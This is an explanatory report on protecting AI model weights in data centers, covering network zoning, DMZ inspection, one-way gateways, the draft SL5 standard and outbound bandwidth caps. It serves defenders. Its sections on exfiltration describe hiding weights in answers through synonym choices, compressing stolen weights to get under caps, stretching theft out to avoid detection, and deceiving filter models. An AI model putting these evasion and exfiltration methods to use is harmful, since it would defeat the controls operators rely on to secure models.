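The job scheduler should be the first to move to its own zone. It takes requests from every researcher, which makes it the most exposed part of management, and it doesn't need to change firmware. From there, it could start and stop jobs but not reach the BMCs. Configuration servers would go in another zone. Guo and colleagues note that supercomputer operators often give fewer people access to these servers than to the rest of management. Each of the four data halls could have its own BMC zone, so that an intruder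 who gets into one hall's BMC network reaches 4,096 accelerators instead of 16,384. That would limit sabotage more than theft, because one hall may well hold a complete copy of the model.

The route administrators take matters as much as the zones. In the 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues describe administrators logging in to the access zone first and continuing from there to the management zone, although they also mention a private encrypted connection. With the first arrangement, an intruder on a shared login server is already one step along the administrators' route. The 2025 draft overlay is stricter and advises operators to keep the access and management paths separate, for instance on different networks. It also cautions that privileges in one zone may not automatically carry over to another.

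Guo and Tomlinson recommend a technical mechanism that requires a person's final approval for the most serious commands, such as moving a model into public service. The same mechanism could cover firmware changes, with an approver from outside the infrastructure team, so that one stolen administrator account would not be enough to reprogram the servers.

### Starting from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is another way to find the boundaries. Engineers developed it to prevent accidents, and a version called STPA-Sec extends it to attacks. According to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), it examines people as well as hardware and software. The analysts begin with losses the owner cannot accept and work back to the decisions that could cause them. Applied to the theft of weights, the steps would be roughly these:

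1. Name the loss. An outsider obtains the weights.
2. Name the hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines these as states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here, a machine that holds weights can send data out of the facility.
3. Turn each hazard around to get a constraint. No machine that holds weights may send data out.
4. Draw the system as controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback between them. For example, a manager approves a model for release and a program copies it to the inference zone.
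5. Look for commands that would be unsafe and work out how they could happen. The manager might approve the wrong file because its label is out of date.

The constraint in step 3 conflicts with the needs of the business, because inference servers hold weights and have to send answers. The team must either make an exception for text that has passed through the gateway or redesign the service. The problem in step 5 doesn't show up in the conduit table. A firewall would let the mislabeled model through because its sender and receiver are both correct. The copying program can prevent the mistake by checking the file's hash against a list of approved models.

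Some evidence suggests that the method finds real faults. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on a service's reliability and found defects whose early correction "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The pilot concerned failures rather than attackers, who can look for whatever the analysts missed.

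In March 2026, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young presented an STPA analysis of an AI data center facing attackers from a state. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, began with the steps of the process and a generic design, then removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary. Only after that did they define what each controller must do. They reached five design decisions, all of which would be costly in the example facility:

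| Decision | Consequence for the example facility |
|---|---|
| Service may be delayed or intermittent | Acceptable for much of training, but not for a public chat service |
| Fixed software and no networking | No daily experiments, public gateway or agents on the web |
| Custom, special-purpose design | The operator could not simply buy standard racks |
| Restricted physical inputs | Fewer deliveries of parts and disks |
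| Minimal staff on site | Broken accelerators wait longer for repair |

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". They also found that they could balance security with usability, and that agreeing on a strategy with executives first could take two days instead of two months. These are the presenters' impressions of their project, and they presented no test of whether the design resists an attack. They acknowledged that the work needed subject experts, as well as a facilitator wherever it departed far from the standard method.

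RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a similar facility with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. The facility would run only inference, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The design still needs zones despite having fewer features, and it uses strict internal partitions with one-way gateways between them.

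Before writing rules for a function's conduits, an ordinary operator could use the same approach on a smaller scale and ask whether the function has to be in the facility. The agent sandbox is a good candidate for removal. If customers run the agents' actions on their own computers, the model's requests can leave through the public gateway like any other answer. The operator can then remove the sandbox and its internet connection from the plan, which gives the inference zone one fewer route to the outside.

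## What belongs in a demilitarized zone, and what can be inspected there?

An AI operator cannot cut every outside connection, because the facility needs data and software and has to answer customers. Industrial plants have a similar problem with production records and software updates, so they send this traffic through a demilitarized zone (DMZ) between the plant and business networks, where staff and software can check each item before it goes further. How well a DMZ protects an AI facility depends on what those checks can find out about a dataset, a customer's question or a model.

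### No connection crosses the DMZ

A DMZ has a firewall on each side. Cisco's *Converged Plantwide Ethernet (CPwE) Design and Implementation Guide*, which describes a joint design with the controller manufacturer Rockwell Automation, gives the basic rule that traffic from either side ends inside the DMZ and none passes straight through. A machine in the DMZ receives data over one connection and sends it on over another.

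A DMZ contains intermediaries, and the systems they connect stay on either side. IEB Media's *Defending the edge using an industrial demilitarized zone* (2015), an article by Rockwell and Cisco, describes several kinds. An application mirror copies data from one system to another, a remote desktop gateway relays an engineer's session, and a reverse proxy fetches pages from a plant server for users outside. Data passes through the DMZ but isn't stored there permanently, so an intruder finds little to steal.

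A feedwater reading's route from the boiler house shows how this works. Plant engineers call the server that keeps the production records a historian.

1. The controller stores the current flow in a register, a numbered location in its memory.
2. The historian reads the register over Modbus, adds a time stamp and stores the value, as OPSWAT's *What is CDR?* explains.
3. A mirroring program in the DMZ copies new values from the historian.
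4. Over a separate connection, the program passes them to a second historian on the office network.
5. An engineer looks up the flow on the office historian.

An intruder on the engineer's computer might falsify the office copy, but has no connection to the controller.

A software patch for the controller travels the other way. Staff download it from the vendor to a patch server in the DMZ, then deploy it from there to the plant. Cisco prefers this partly because it leaves time to test the patch, as plants usually do before using one. In the boiler house, an engineer could load the patch onto a spare controller and check that the controller still adjusts the valve twice a second. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) advises installing patches during a scheduled maintenance window and having a recovery plan in case one fails.

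Cisco and Rockwell also forbid any protocol from passing through both firewalls on the same port at the same time. In 2003 the Slammer worm spread from one database server to the next through a single port. If both firewalls had that port open, a worm like Slammer could infect a machine in the DMZ and then spread into the plant the same way. Modbus and similar protocols must stay inside the plant because they can start and stop machinery.

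The machines in the DMZ are exposed because they connect to outside networks. NIST recommends monitoring them closely and patching them before other equipment. If an intruder takes one over, a well-designed plant can disconnect the whole DMZ and keep running. If the example facility did this, it could continue training on data it had already approved, but its public service would stop immediately.

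### One-way gateways

Unlike a firewall, a one-way gateway does not depend on settings that an intruder could change. It typically has a light transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with an optical fiber between them and no fiber for the return direction. Owl Cyber Defense's *OSIsoft® PI System Historian Replication Use Cases* reports hundreds of installations that use the company's gateways to copy historians out of plants.

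On an ordinary internet connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender resends anything that is missing. A one-way gateway blocks these confirmations, so the sender cannot detect lost packets. Even a two-way DMZ can make delivery less reliable. The trade article *moving process data across segmented networks*, which promotes an alternative, points out that the delivery guarantees of the messaging protocol MQTT do not carry through a chain of hand-offs.

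A plant can usually tolerate small gaps in its data, since one missing minute hardly changes an hourly total, but a single lost packet leaves a large file with a hash that doesn't match the original. A 2 TB dataset fills about 1.3 billion packets of 1,500 bytes, so even a link that loses only one packet in a billion will lose about one per transfer on average. The operator can send everything twice, or add redundant data from which the receiver can rebuild missing packets.

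The loss of remote control is often a bigger problem. A burner manufacturer cannot log in through an outbound gateway to fix a fault, and an office engineer cannot request a reading that the historian has not already sent. A second gateway in the opposite direction restores both abilities. But the two gateways together form a two-way connection, so an intruder could send instructions through one and receive stolen data through the other.

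In the ten-zone plan, the conduit from data staging to datasets is a good place for a one-way gateway because data only has to move inward there. The gateway would prevent weights from leaving by that route even if an intruder controlled the machines at both ends.

### Allowing a read and refusing a write

Firewalls inside a plant can check the content of messages as well as their addresses, because industrial traffic is unusually simple. Plants use relatively few protocols. Cisco's *Industrial Automation Security 3.0 Design Guide* (2025) lists six protocols or protocol families that the inspection software Snort can decode, including Modbus. The messages are also short. According to NI's *Modbus Protocol in Depth*, a Modbus command and its data cannot exceed 253 bytes. The traffic is also so repetitive that Cisco recommends recording it for two weeks and then looking for departures from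 the pattern.

Every Modbus command begins with a function code. In the specification, *Modbus Application Protocol V1 1b*, code 3 reads registers and code 6 writes to one. Suppose the boiler controller keeps the feedwater flow in register 100 and the valve position in register 200. Without their addressing headers, two possible commands look like this in hexadecimal (base 16):

| Command | Bytes |
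|---|---|
| Read one register, starting at 100 | 03 00 64 00 01 |
| Set register 200 to 0, which closes the valve | 06 00 C8 00 00 |

Both commands are five bytes long and go to the same port, so a firewall that checks only addresses and ports cannot tell them apart. A firewall that reads the function code can. The engineer could write this rule for the historian:

- Sender: the historian
- Receiver: the boiler controller, port 502
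- Function code: 3
- Register: 100, one register only
- Any other message from the historian to the controller: drop

Snort has separate Modbus options for the function code and for the data that follows it, which includes the register number. The rule blocks code 6 and also code 5, which switches a single output on or off, although the engineer listed neither. An intruder who takes over the historian can still read the flow but cannot close the valve. The read-only rule for the example facility's power meters could take the same form.

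The rule cannot verify that a reading is true. It also helps less when a machine legitimately needs to write. If the operators' display sets the valve position, the firewall must allow code 6 and can only check that the value is within a safe range.

Cisco's *Segment the Network into Smaller Trust Zones* warns that deep inspection of traffic between controllers may delay messages, or stop production if it raises a false alarm. It recommends simple filters there and closer inspection of traffic between the plant floor and the servers above it, where a wrongly blocked message would not stop production.

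### Checks on an AI facility's traffic

An AI facility needs at least four DMZ services. The data staging zone and the public gateway in the ten-zone plan already provide most of them. A few of the messages these services handle are as simple as a Modbus command, but most contain text, software or model weights, which are much harder to inspect.

| DMZ service | What a check can establish | What it cannot establish |
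|---|---|---|
| Staging for outside datasets | Source, hash, format, size, known malware | Whether someone wrote some of the text to corrupt the model |
| Mirror for software packages and containers | Publisher's signature, version, known malware | Whether the publisher's own code contains a hidden backdoor |
| AI gateway for questions and answers | Customer's account, length and number of requests, known attacks | Whether a question hides instructions or an answer hides weights |
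| Release point for finished models | Which file is leaving, who approved it, where it is going | Whether someone sabotaged the model during training |

### Datasets and software

Outside datasets arrive at data transfer nodes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires a staging area physically separate from internal systems, where data stays until it passes automated screening. The screening covers anything a model might read, including images, audio, code and configuration files. Data that fails goes into quarantine for a person to review.

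Checks on files are fairly dependable. A hash can confirm that a file is the one the publisher listed, and converting documents to plain text removes programs hidden in them. These checks do not help against poisoned data, which are examples that an attacker has written to change how a model behaves, because the harmful part is the wording and the file may otherwise be normal. The SL5 draft acknowledges that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and asks operators to invest in research on better ones.

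Even a fairly good detector would create a lot of work for human reviewers. Suppose 10 million documents arrive in a day and 100 of them are poisoned. If the detector catches half of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will quarantine about 10,050 documents, of which only 50 are poisoned. If each reviewer can check 200 documents a day, the operator would need about 50 reviewers. They would never see the 50 poisoned documents that the detector missed.

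The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows operators to review only a sample of the quarantined data, provided the sample is large enough to show how well the detector works. Operators can discard the rest, because losing 10,000 web pages out of 10 million hardly affects training. The standard also requires a record of which detector version screened each item, so that operators can rescan old data when detectors improve. If a rescan finds poisoned text in data already used to train a model, the operator will have to test the model and perhaps retrain it.

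A software mirror is an internal copy of a public software library. Servers install packages and containers (programs bundled with everything they need to run) from the mirror and never connect to the public source. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. The attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to a public index, under the same name as a genuine PyTorch component, and the installer downloaded the public version. A mirror that takes each package from one fixed source would not have fetched the fake, but one that copies the public index would have passed it on.

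Code from a known source can still be malicious. In 2024 the criminal group NullBulge poisoned legitimate code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub, so anyone who checked only the source could have accepted the code. A signature also shows who published a package, but not whether an intruder changed the code before it was signed.

An operator can hold new releases in the mirror for a few days in case someone else discovers a problem. This also delays security fixes, and Guo and Tomlinson report that attackers now exploit newly published flaws much sooner than they did in 2018. A reasonable compromise is to test urgent fixes immediately and delay ordinary updates.

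### Questions and answers

The AI gateway works much like a plant's reverse proxy. The customer's connection ends there, and the gateway opens its own connection to an inference server. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the usual permission rules for web services are often inadequate here because the requests are longer and more general. An engineer can work out exactly what a Modbus command will do from its five bytes, but can't do the same for a paragraph of English because its effect depends on the model that processes it.

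Operators can use another AI model to screen questions, but attackers can try to deceive that model too. The SL5 draft mentions inputs designed to compromise models that review code, and a filter at the gateway is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Operators can limit the damage by letting the filter only pass or block messages, and by giving it no tools and no access to other customers' data.

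An intruder who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the model in its answers. The crudest method is to include the weights as long strings of letters and digits, which a filter can easily detect. A program that encodes the data in its choice of synonyms, for example writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, is harder to notice. An ordinary-looking answer with 50 such choices carries 50 bits of stolen data.

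The SL5 draft recommends monitoring for steganography, the practice of hiding data inside other data. A filter cannot recognize every scheme, but inspection forces a thief to use slow methods. At 50 hidden bits per answer, sending the example model's 2 TB would take 320 billion answers, and a cap on outbound bandwidth could slow the theft further. Images and downloadable files can hide far more data than text, so the gateway should allow them only where customers need them. It can also re-encode images, which often destroys hidden data.

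### Finished models

The ten-zone plan has no route for a finished model to leave the building. A company that serves its models from other sites needs one and should add a release zone rather than a firewall exception.

Industrial sites place copies of data in the DMZ. A copy of the feedwater readings helps protect the boiler because office staff no longer need to reach the original. The same practice can reduce security in an AI data center, because a copy of the weights would put the whole model in one of the zones closest to the outside.

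The operator can reduce this risk by encrypting the model inside the weights zone and sending the key to the other site by a separate route. The release server then cannot open the file, but it can still check the file's hash, size and destination. It should delete the file after the other site confirms receipt. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires encrypted physical media instead of a network connection for transfers that exceed its outbound limit.

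The standard also recommends that two authorized people approve sensitive operations on protected models. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to release a model, but it does not show that the model is sound. If someone sabotaged the model during training, the approved file will contain the sabotage and still have the correct hash.

### Encrypted traffic

Most of these checks require readable data. When traffic is encrypted, a firewall between the two ends can inspect little more than the addresses, timing and amount of data. NIST warns that intrusion detection systems may then miss attacks or raise false alarms.

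Plants can have this problem too. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describes a secure version of Modbus that runs on port 802 and uses TLS, the protocol that protects websites. It lets a controller verify who sent a command, which ordinary Modbus cannot do. However, if the traffic is encrypted, a firewall can no longer distinguish a read from a write.

The operator can let the firewall decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. This takes computing power and adds some delay, but the security risk may be a bigger drawback. The firewall needs the keys and holds the decrypted traffic while inspecting it, so an intruder who takes over the firewall can read all the traffic that passes through.

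A DMZ avoids some of this drawback because its services have to decrypt the traffic anyway. The gateway must read a question to filter it, and the mirror must open a package to scan it. The operator can inspect the data there and keep the connections on both sides encrypted. NIST similarly suggests that plant operators monitor traffic before encryption or after decryption, for example with software on the machines themselves.

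This solution does not work for the weights. The SL5 draft calls for data paths that keep data encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, which encrypts it again before the rest of the server can read it. This protects the weights from an intruder on the server, but it also prevents inspection along the way. A thief can also encrypt stolen data before sending it through a permitted channel. The safest rule is to refuse any outgoing file that the scanner cannot open, except for approved models at the release point.

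### Delays and exceptions

Researchers may object that a DMZ slows their work, for example by making them wait several days for a software package they need for an experiment that afternoon. If the operator opens a direct connection for each urgent request, much of the traffic will eventually bypass the DMZ. Cisco insists on a single path in and out of the plant, which is harder to maintain in a company whose researchers constantly need something new.

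Much of the delay depends on scanning capacity, which the operator can plan for. Suppose the example facility takes in 20 TB of outside data a day and one scanning server can check 100 megabytes per second, or 8.6 TB a day. Two servers would fall 2.7 TB further behind each day. Three would keep up, but they would need almost a week to clear the 40 TB backlog from a two-day breakdown. Four could clear it in less than three days. A few extra servers cost little compared with leaving thousands of accelerators idle.

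Human review is harder to expand, so the operator should reserve it for items that researchers cannot do without. The operator can discard a suspicious web page, but a person should promptly examine a suspicious package that an experiment depends on. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows code that has not passed full human review to run in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. A researcher could try a new package there on a small model while the mirror completes its checks.

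Some exceptions will still be necessary. Each should have an owner and an expiry date, and repeated requests for the same exception suggest that the DMZ lacks a service people need. The objection is strongest for experiments that need both new code and the protected weights, because someone has to review that code before it runs, and more scanning servers will do little to shorten the wait.

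## Can a cap on outbound bandwidth protect model weights when inspection fails?

Checks in a DMZ can miss stolen data that a thief has encrypted or hidden in ordinary text. An operator can also use egress limiting, or a bandwidth cap, to restrict how much data leaves, whatever it contains. Model weights are very large, while most of what a training cluster needs to send out, such as error curves and written answers, is small. If the only route out is slow enough, copying the weights takes months, but the legitimate data still fits.

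### How slow is slow enough?

If the stolen file has S bytes and the cap is B bits per second, the theft takes this many days:

t = 8 × S / (86,400 × B)

At a cap of 1 Mbit/s (a million bits per second), transferring the example facility's 2 TB of weights would take about 185 days. At 10 Mbit/s it would take 18.5 days, compared with 40 seconds through a single accelerator's port.

A 1 Mbit/s link can carry a lot of text, even though it is slow for a home internet connection. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 4 bytes per token, the link carries about 31,000 tokens a second. If each answer appears at 50 tokens a second, about 625 people can receive answers at once, which is plenty for a research team but far too few for a popular public service.

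The cap has to apply to total outbound traffic across the whole boundary. If the operator gave each of the 228 racks its own allowance of 1 Mbit/s, a thief who controlled them all could take the model in under 20 hours. The cap should also be set in hardware, for example by using a link that cannot run faster than the cap, because an intruder may be able to change a software setting.

Incoming data can also use up the cap, because ordinary two-way connections send confirmations back out. If the facility takes in 20 TB of outside data a day and sends one 40-byte confirmation for every two packets, the confirmations add up to about 25 Mbit/s of outbound traffic. A one-way gateway avoids this traffic.

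### The draft SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on a cap on outbound bandwidth as the last barrier to the theft of model weights. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a contributor listed only as Guy wrote it as members of the SL5 Task Force, a project of a US nonprofit that Reiner heads. The project aims to let US AI companies reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Version 0.1 of the standard, a preliminary draft, came out in March 2026 and appears to be the latest version as of early December.

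The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It puts the weights behind two boundaries:

| Area | Contents | Network connections |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 Network | Research computers, lower-risk models, confined machines for experiments | None to the outside world; encrypted links between its own sites |
| Weight Enclave, inside the SL5 Network | Protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them | A capped outbound link to the SL5 Network; none directly to other enclaves |

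The SL5 Network is air-gapped, so a thief who gets data through the cap still has to get it out of a network with no external connection. Each Weight Enclave must be in a single physical facility. Data too large for the outbound limit travels on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

Control SC-7(10) in the SL5 draft, which takes its number from NIST's catalog of security controls, calls for hardware that enforces a fixed maximum outbound rate. The draft gives no figure and tells each organization to calculate one from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The protected models must also be "substantially larger than required outputs", according to the draft. Where they are not, the organization needs other controls.

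Operators can make that condition easier to meet by sending less data. The draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If a model writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the traffic by 95%. A model inside the enclave could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out.

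Logs are harder to fit under the cap. A limit of 1 Mbit/s shared among 16,384 accelerators leaves each one less than 8 bytes a second, too little for even a short log entry. The operator would have to put most of the monitoring system inside the enclave and send out only alerts and summaries.

### A conduit with a capacity

In ISA/IEC 62443 terms, the SL5 Network is a zone and the Weight Enclave is a smaller zone within it, which the standard allows. In the ten-zone plan, one enclave would contain the weights, training and inference zones, and all conduits leaving those three zones would share a single cap. If the operator instead capped five of these conduits separately at 1 Mbit/s each, an attacker using all five could steal the weights in 37 days rather than the 185 days needed under a shared 1 Mbit/s cap.

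The industrial requirements for restricted data flow cover which messages may cross a boundary but not how much data may cross, so a bandwidth cap would be an addition to them. A plant would gain little from a cap, because it protects only things that are large, and few industrial secrets or commands are. For example, the Modbus command that closes the boiler's valve is five bytes long, and a 1 Mbit/s link could carry about 25,000 such commands a second.

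An AI operator can include a bandwidth limit in the conduit's specification. The entry for test results leaving the training zone would then list the sender, receiver, permitted formats and maximum rate. The rate is the easiest of these to verify, because an engineer can measure it without understanding the data.

### What laboratories have deployed

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls in *Activating ASL3 Protections* in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The controls were among more than 100 new security measures, and Anthropic described them as more experimental than the rest. Building them had already helped engineers understand what data was leaving the company's systems, since they had to know this before they could limit it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to finish stealing the model weights before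 someone noticed.

Anthropic listed the caps first among ten controls in its February 2026 risk report. Its August report still lists them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of the August report and did not identify the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the caps have known gaps. None of these documents gives the bandwidth limit. Anthropic also says its protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, which are the attackers the SL5 draft is meant to address.

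Anthropic has since changed its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An operator needs both this restriction on where data can go and a cap on how much can go there.

Anthropic's work on full isolation is at an earlier stage. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to simulate isolated networks at very small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future" (Anthropic, 2026). It had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security.

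Less is public about OpenAI. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* mentions restrictions on outbound traffic to protect unreleased weights, but does not mention a cap on volume. In August 2026, CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI was adding controls to further isolate its networks.

### Smaller copies

The 185-day figure assumes that the thief sends the weights exactly as the facility trained them. Operators often shrink models to run them more cheaply. At 4 bits per parameter, the example model is 0.5 TB and takes 46 days to steal at 1 Mbit/s.

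A thief can go further than an operator, because a stolen copy doesn't have to be ready to run. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. The thief would have to train the copy further to restore it, at far lower cost than training a model from scratch. Applied to the example facility, the range looks like this:

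| Copy | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained, 2 bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| 16 times smaller | 125 GB | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 100 times smaller | 20 GB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |

The lower rows are less certain. Brown and colleagues demonstrated the 16-fold reduction on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a standard knowledge test fell by 1.6%. They argue that higher ratios are possible largely because there are signs that bigger models compress more easily. The example model is more than 600 times bigger than the one they restored.

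An operator still has to plan for the smallest copy of the weights that would be worth stealing. For a 20 GB copy to take 185 days to transfer out, the example facility would need a cap of 10 kbit/s, which carries about 310 tokens a second. That would be enough for a few researchers but hardly for a whole company.

### Patient thieves

A cap only delays a theft, so its value depends on whether someone notices in time. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability p of detecting the thief each day. The chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds is then:

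P(success) = (1 − p)^T

If the daily chance of detection, p, is 1%, a 185-day theft succeeds about 16% of the time, but an 11.6-day theft succeeds 89% of the time. Raising p to 10% cuts the shorter theft's success rate to about 30%. Good monitoring therefore matters as much as a slower link, particularly if the thief can compress the weights.

In practice, p depends on how much of the link's capacity the thief tries to use. A thief who fills the link for months blocks legitimate traffic, and users will complain. One who takes only a tenth of the capacity is harder to spot but needs five years to copy the full 2 TB, by which time the model will probably be obsolete. If the copy is 100 times smaller, the same thief needs less than three weeks.

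The operator can make slow theft harder by restricting what the link may carry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message leave an inference server only if it answers an incoming request. An intruder inside then needs an accomplice outside to keep sending requests, and the operator can look for that accomplice by checking customers' identities and watching for unusual accounts. Anthropic's October update describes a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Such checks also make it harder to hide stolen data in an answer, because the thief has to alter what the model would have written.

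### Answers, algorithms and keys

A cap does not stop distillation, because the imitating model learns from answers that the link is meant to carry. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they noticeably improve the imitating model at high-risk tasks. If each transcript has 10,000 tokens, 10,000 transcripts come to 400 megabytes, which a 1 Mbit/s link could carry in less than an hour.

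Defenses against distillation have to make the answers less useful to copy. Anthropic summarizes the main model's reasoning and uses a smaller model to paraphrase some of the text the main model writes between actions. In its tests, this clearly reduced what an imitator gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

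Some of an AI company's secrets are too small for any bandwidth cap to protect. Thiergart, in her talk *Security*, says that an important algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. At 200 bytes, it would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in less than two milliseconds and a 1 kbit/s link in less than two seconds. Only access controls and inspection can protect such secrets, and inspection is weak because a few lines of code are easy to disguise or memorize.

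Encryption keys are just as small, and encrypted copies of the weights may already be outside the enclave. If a company ships models on encrypted disks, a thief who has copied a disk needs only a key of perhaps 32 bytes to read 2 TB of weights. The operator should keep keys in hardware that never releases them to ordinary servers.

### Services that send out large volumes

The cap is least effective for a popular public service. Sending text to 100,000 people at 50 tokens a second each requires 160 Mbit/s, and an intruder who used all of that capacity could send 2 TB in about 28 hours. Images and video need much more bandwidth than text. A one-megabyte image is as large as 250,000 tokens, and a single video stream can exceed 1 Mbit/s.

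Compressing the answers allows a tighter cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026; two of the five authors work at Anthropic) examines how far they can be compressed. A language model can predict likely next words, so if the sender and receiver have the same model, the sender needs to transmit only what the model fails to predict. Earlier work had reduced Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size this way. Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite the answer concisely before compressing it, which reduced it to about 3% of its original size.

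Compressing answers to 3% of their size cuts the bandwidth needed to serve 100,000 people from 160 Mbit/s to 4.8 Mbit/s. With the cap lowered to match, stealing the uncompressed 2 TB of weights takes about 39 days instead of 28 hours. A server outside the enclave can expand the answers with a small model that isn't secret. The operator pays for the extra computing, and customers receive a shortened version of what the large model wrote.

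Rinberg and colleagues also tested a method that needs to send only ten bits across the boundary. A small model attempts a problem, then asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed but the large model could solve. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38%. Much of the gain came from the small model's extra thinking. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23% of the problems it had failed with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition problems, it did better without the large model's help. The method therefore cannot yet replace sending the large model's actual answers.

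Operators can also separate models by how much protection they need. The example facility could keep its newest model behind a 1 Mbit/s cap and serve its earlier, public model from inference racks with a much faster link, accepting that the public model is easier to steal. This requires splitting the enclave, because otherwise a thief could move the new weights to the inference racks and send them out from there.

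The SL5 draft is stricter. Its network has no publicly accessible systems, so a model that needs SL5 protection cannot serve the public. The draft is written for a company whose models do most of their valuable work internally, by automating AI research. Thiergart's talk leaves open whether a company that depends on sales to customers could continue inference at SL5.

### Training at several sites

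The cap also limits where a company can train. When several sites train one model together, they have to repeatedly combine their gradients, which are corrections to the weights. A full set of gradients is about as large as the model. If two sites each send the other 2 TB of gradients every ten seconds, they need 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, more than a million times the example cap.

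Exchanging gradients less often reduces the traffic but doesn't remove the conflict. Even one full exchange a day needs an average of 185 Mbit/s, which is enough to carry the model's weights out in a day. Compressing the gradients reduces the bandwidth needed, but a thief can also compress the weights.

Under the SL5 draft, the sites would therefore have to exchange gradients on disks, which can move a lot of data. A 2 TB disk that takes four hours to reach the other site delivers the equivalent of 1.1 Gbit/s. But the sites would have to work alone between deliveries, whereas ordinary training combines gradients every few seconds. The draft suggests daily disk exchanges for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but calls the idea speculative. It acknowledges that training across distant sites may prove infeasible under the rule.

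One of the paper's main open questions is whether long-distance links can be made safe against the most capable states, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. The paper calls for evidence on this, and for ways to train across sites using physical media.

The example facility avoids the problem because all its accelerators are in one building. The draft is less clear about a five-building campus such as Meta's. It limits an enclave to a "single physical facility" but also requires enclave traffic between buildings to run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even when encrypted. If each building counts as a separate facility, a company would have to redesign either its training method or the site to train one model across the campus.

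## Can the network that joins the accelerators be divided into zones?

A bandwidth cap works at the edge of the training cluster because little data has to leave the cluster. Inside it, the example facility's accelerators can exchange more data in one second than a 1 Mbit/s cap would let out in 200 years. The ten-zone plan therefore keeps all 16,384 accelerators in one zone, so an intruder on one server has direct access to the network that joins all the others.

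### Collective operations

Companies train large models by running many copies of the model at once, each on different examples. At each step, every copy computes its own gradients. The copies must apply the same corrections to their weights to stay identical, so the accelerators add up the gradients from all the copies and send the total to each copy, a collective operation called all-reduce.

A trillion-parameter model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so suppose the example facility spreads each copy over 200 accelerators. Each accelerator then handles 10 GB of the 2 TB of gradients, and the facility has room for about 80 copies. Each accelerator has to combine its 10 GB with the matching 10 GB from every other copy.

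A common method is ring all-reduce. With four machines, it works like this:

1. The machines form a ring, and each splits its data into four pieces.
2. Each machine sends one piece to the next machine, which adds its own version of that piece and passes on the sum. After three rounds, each machine has the complete total for one piece.
3. The machines pass the finished totals around the ring for three more rounds, until all of them have all four.

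Each machine sends six quarter-size pieces, or 1.5 times its data. With N machines and S bytes of data, each machine sends:

D = 2 × (N − 1)/N × S

For large rings, D is close to 2S regardless of the number of machines. With 10 GB of data, each accelerator sends 19.75 GB in a ring of 80 and almost exactly 20 GB in a ring of 16,384. At 400 Gbit/s, sending either amount takes about 0.4 seconds.

A ring would be easy to describe in firewall rules, because each machine sends data to only one neighbor. Traffic in a mixture-of-experts model is less predictable, because its destinations depend on the text. The model contains many smaller networks, called experts, on different accelerators, and a router inside the model chooses a few experts for each token. Each accelerator sends its tokens' data to the machines that hold those experts, then collects the results. All the accelerators in the group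 do this at the same time, in an operation called all-to-all.

A group of 64 accelerators has 64 × 63 = 4,032 sender-receiver pairs. The whole example facility has 16,384 × 16,383, or about 268 million. No single operation needs all of these pairs, but the job scheduler may put a group on different machines each time, so almost any pair could eventually have a legitimate reason to communicate.

### Too much traffic for a firewall

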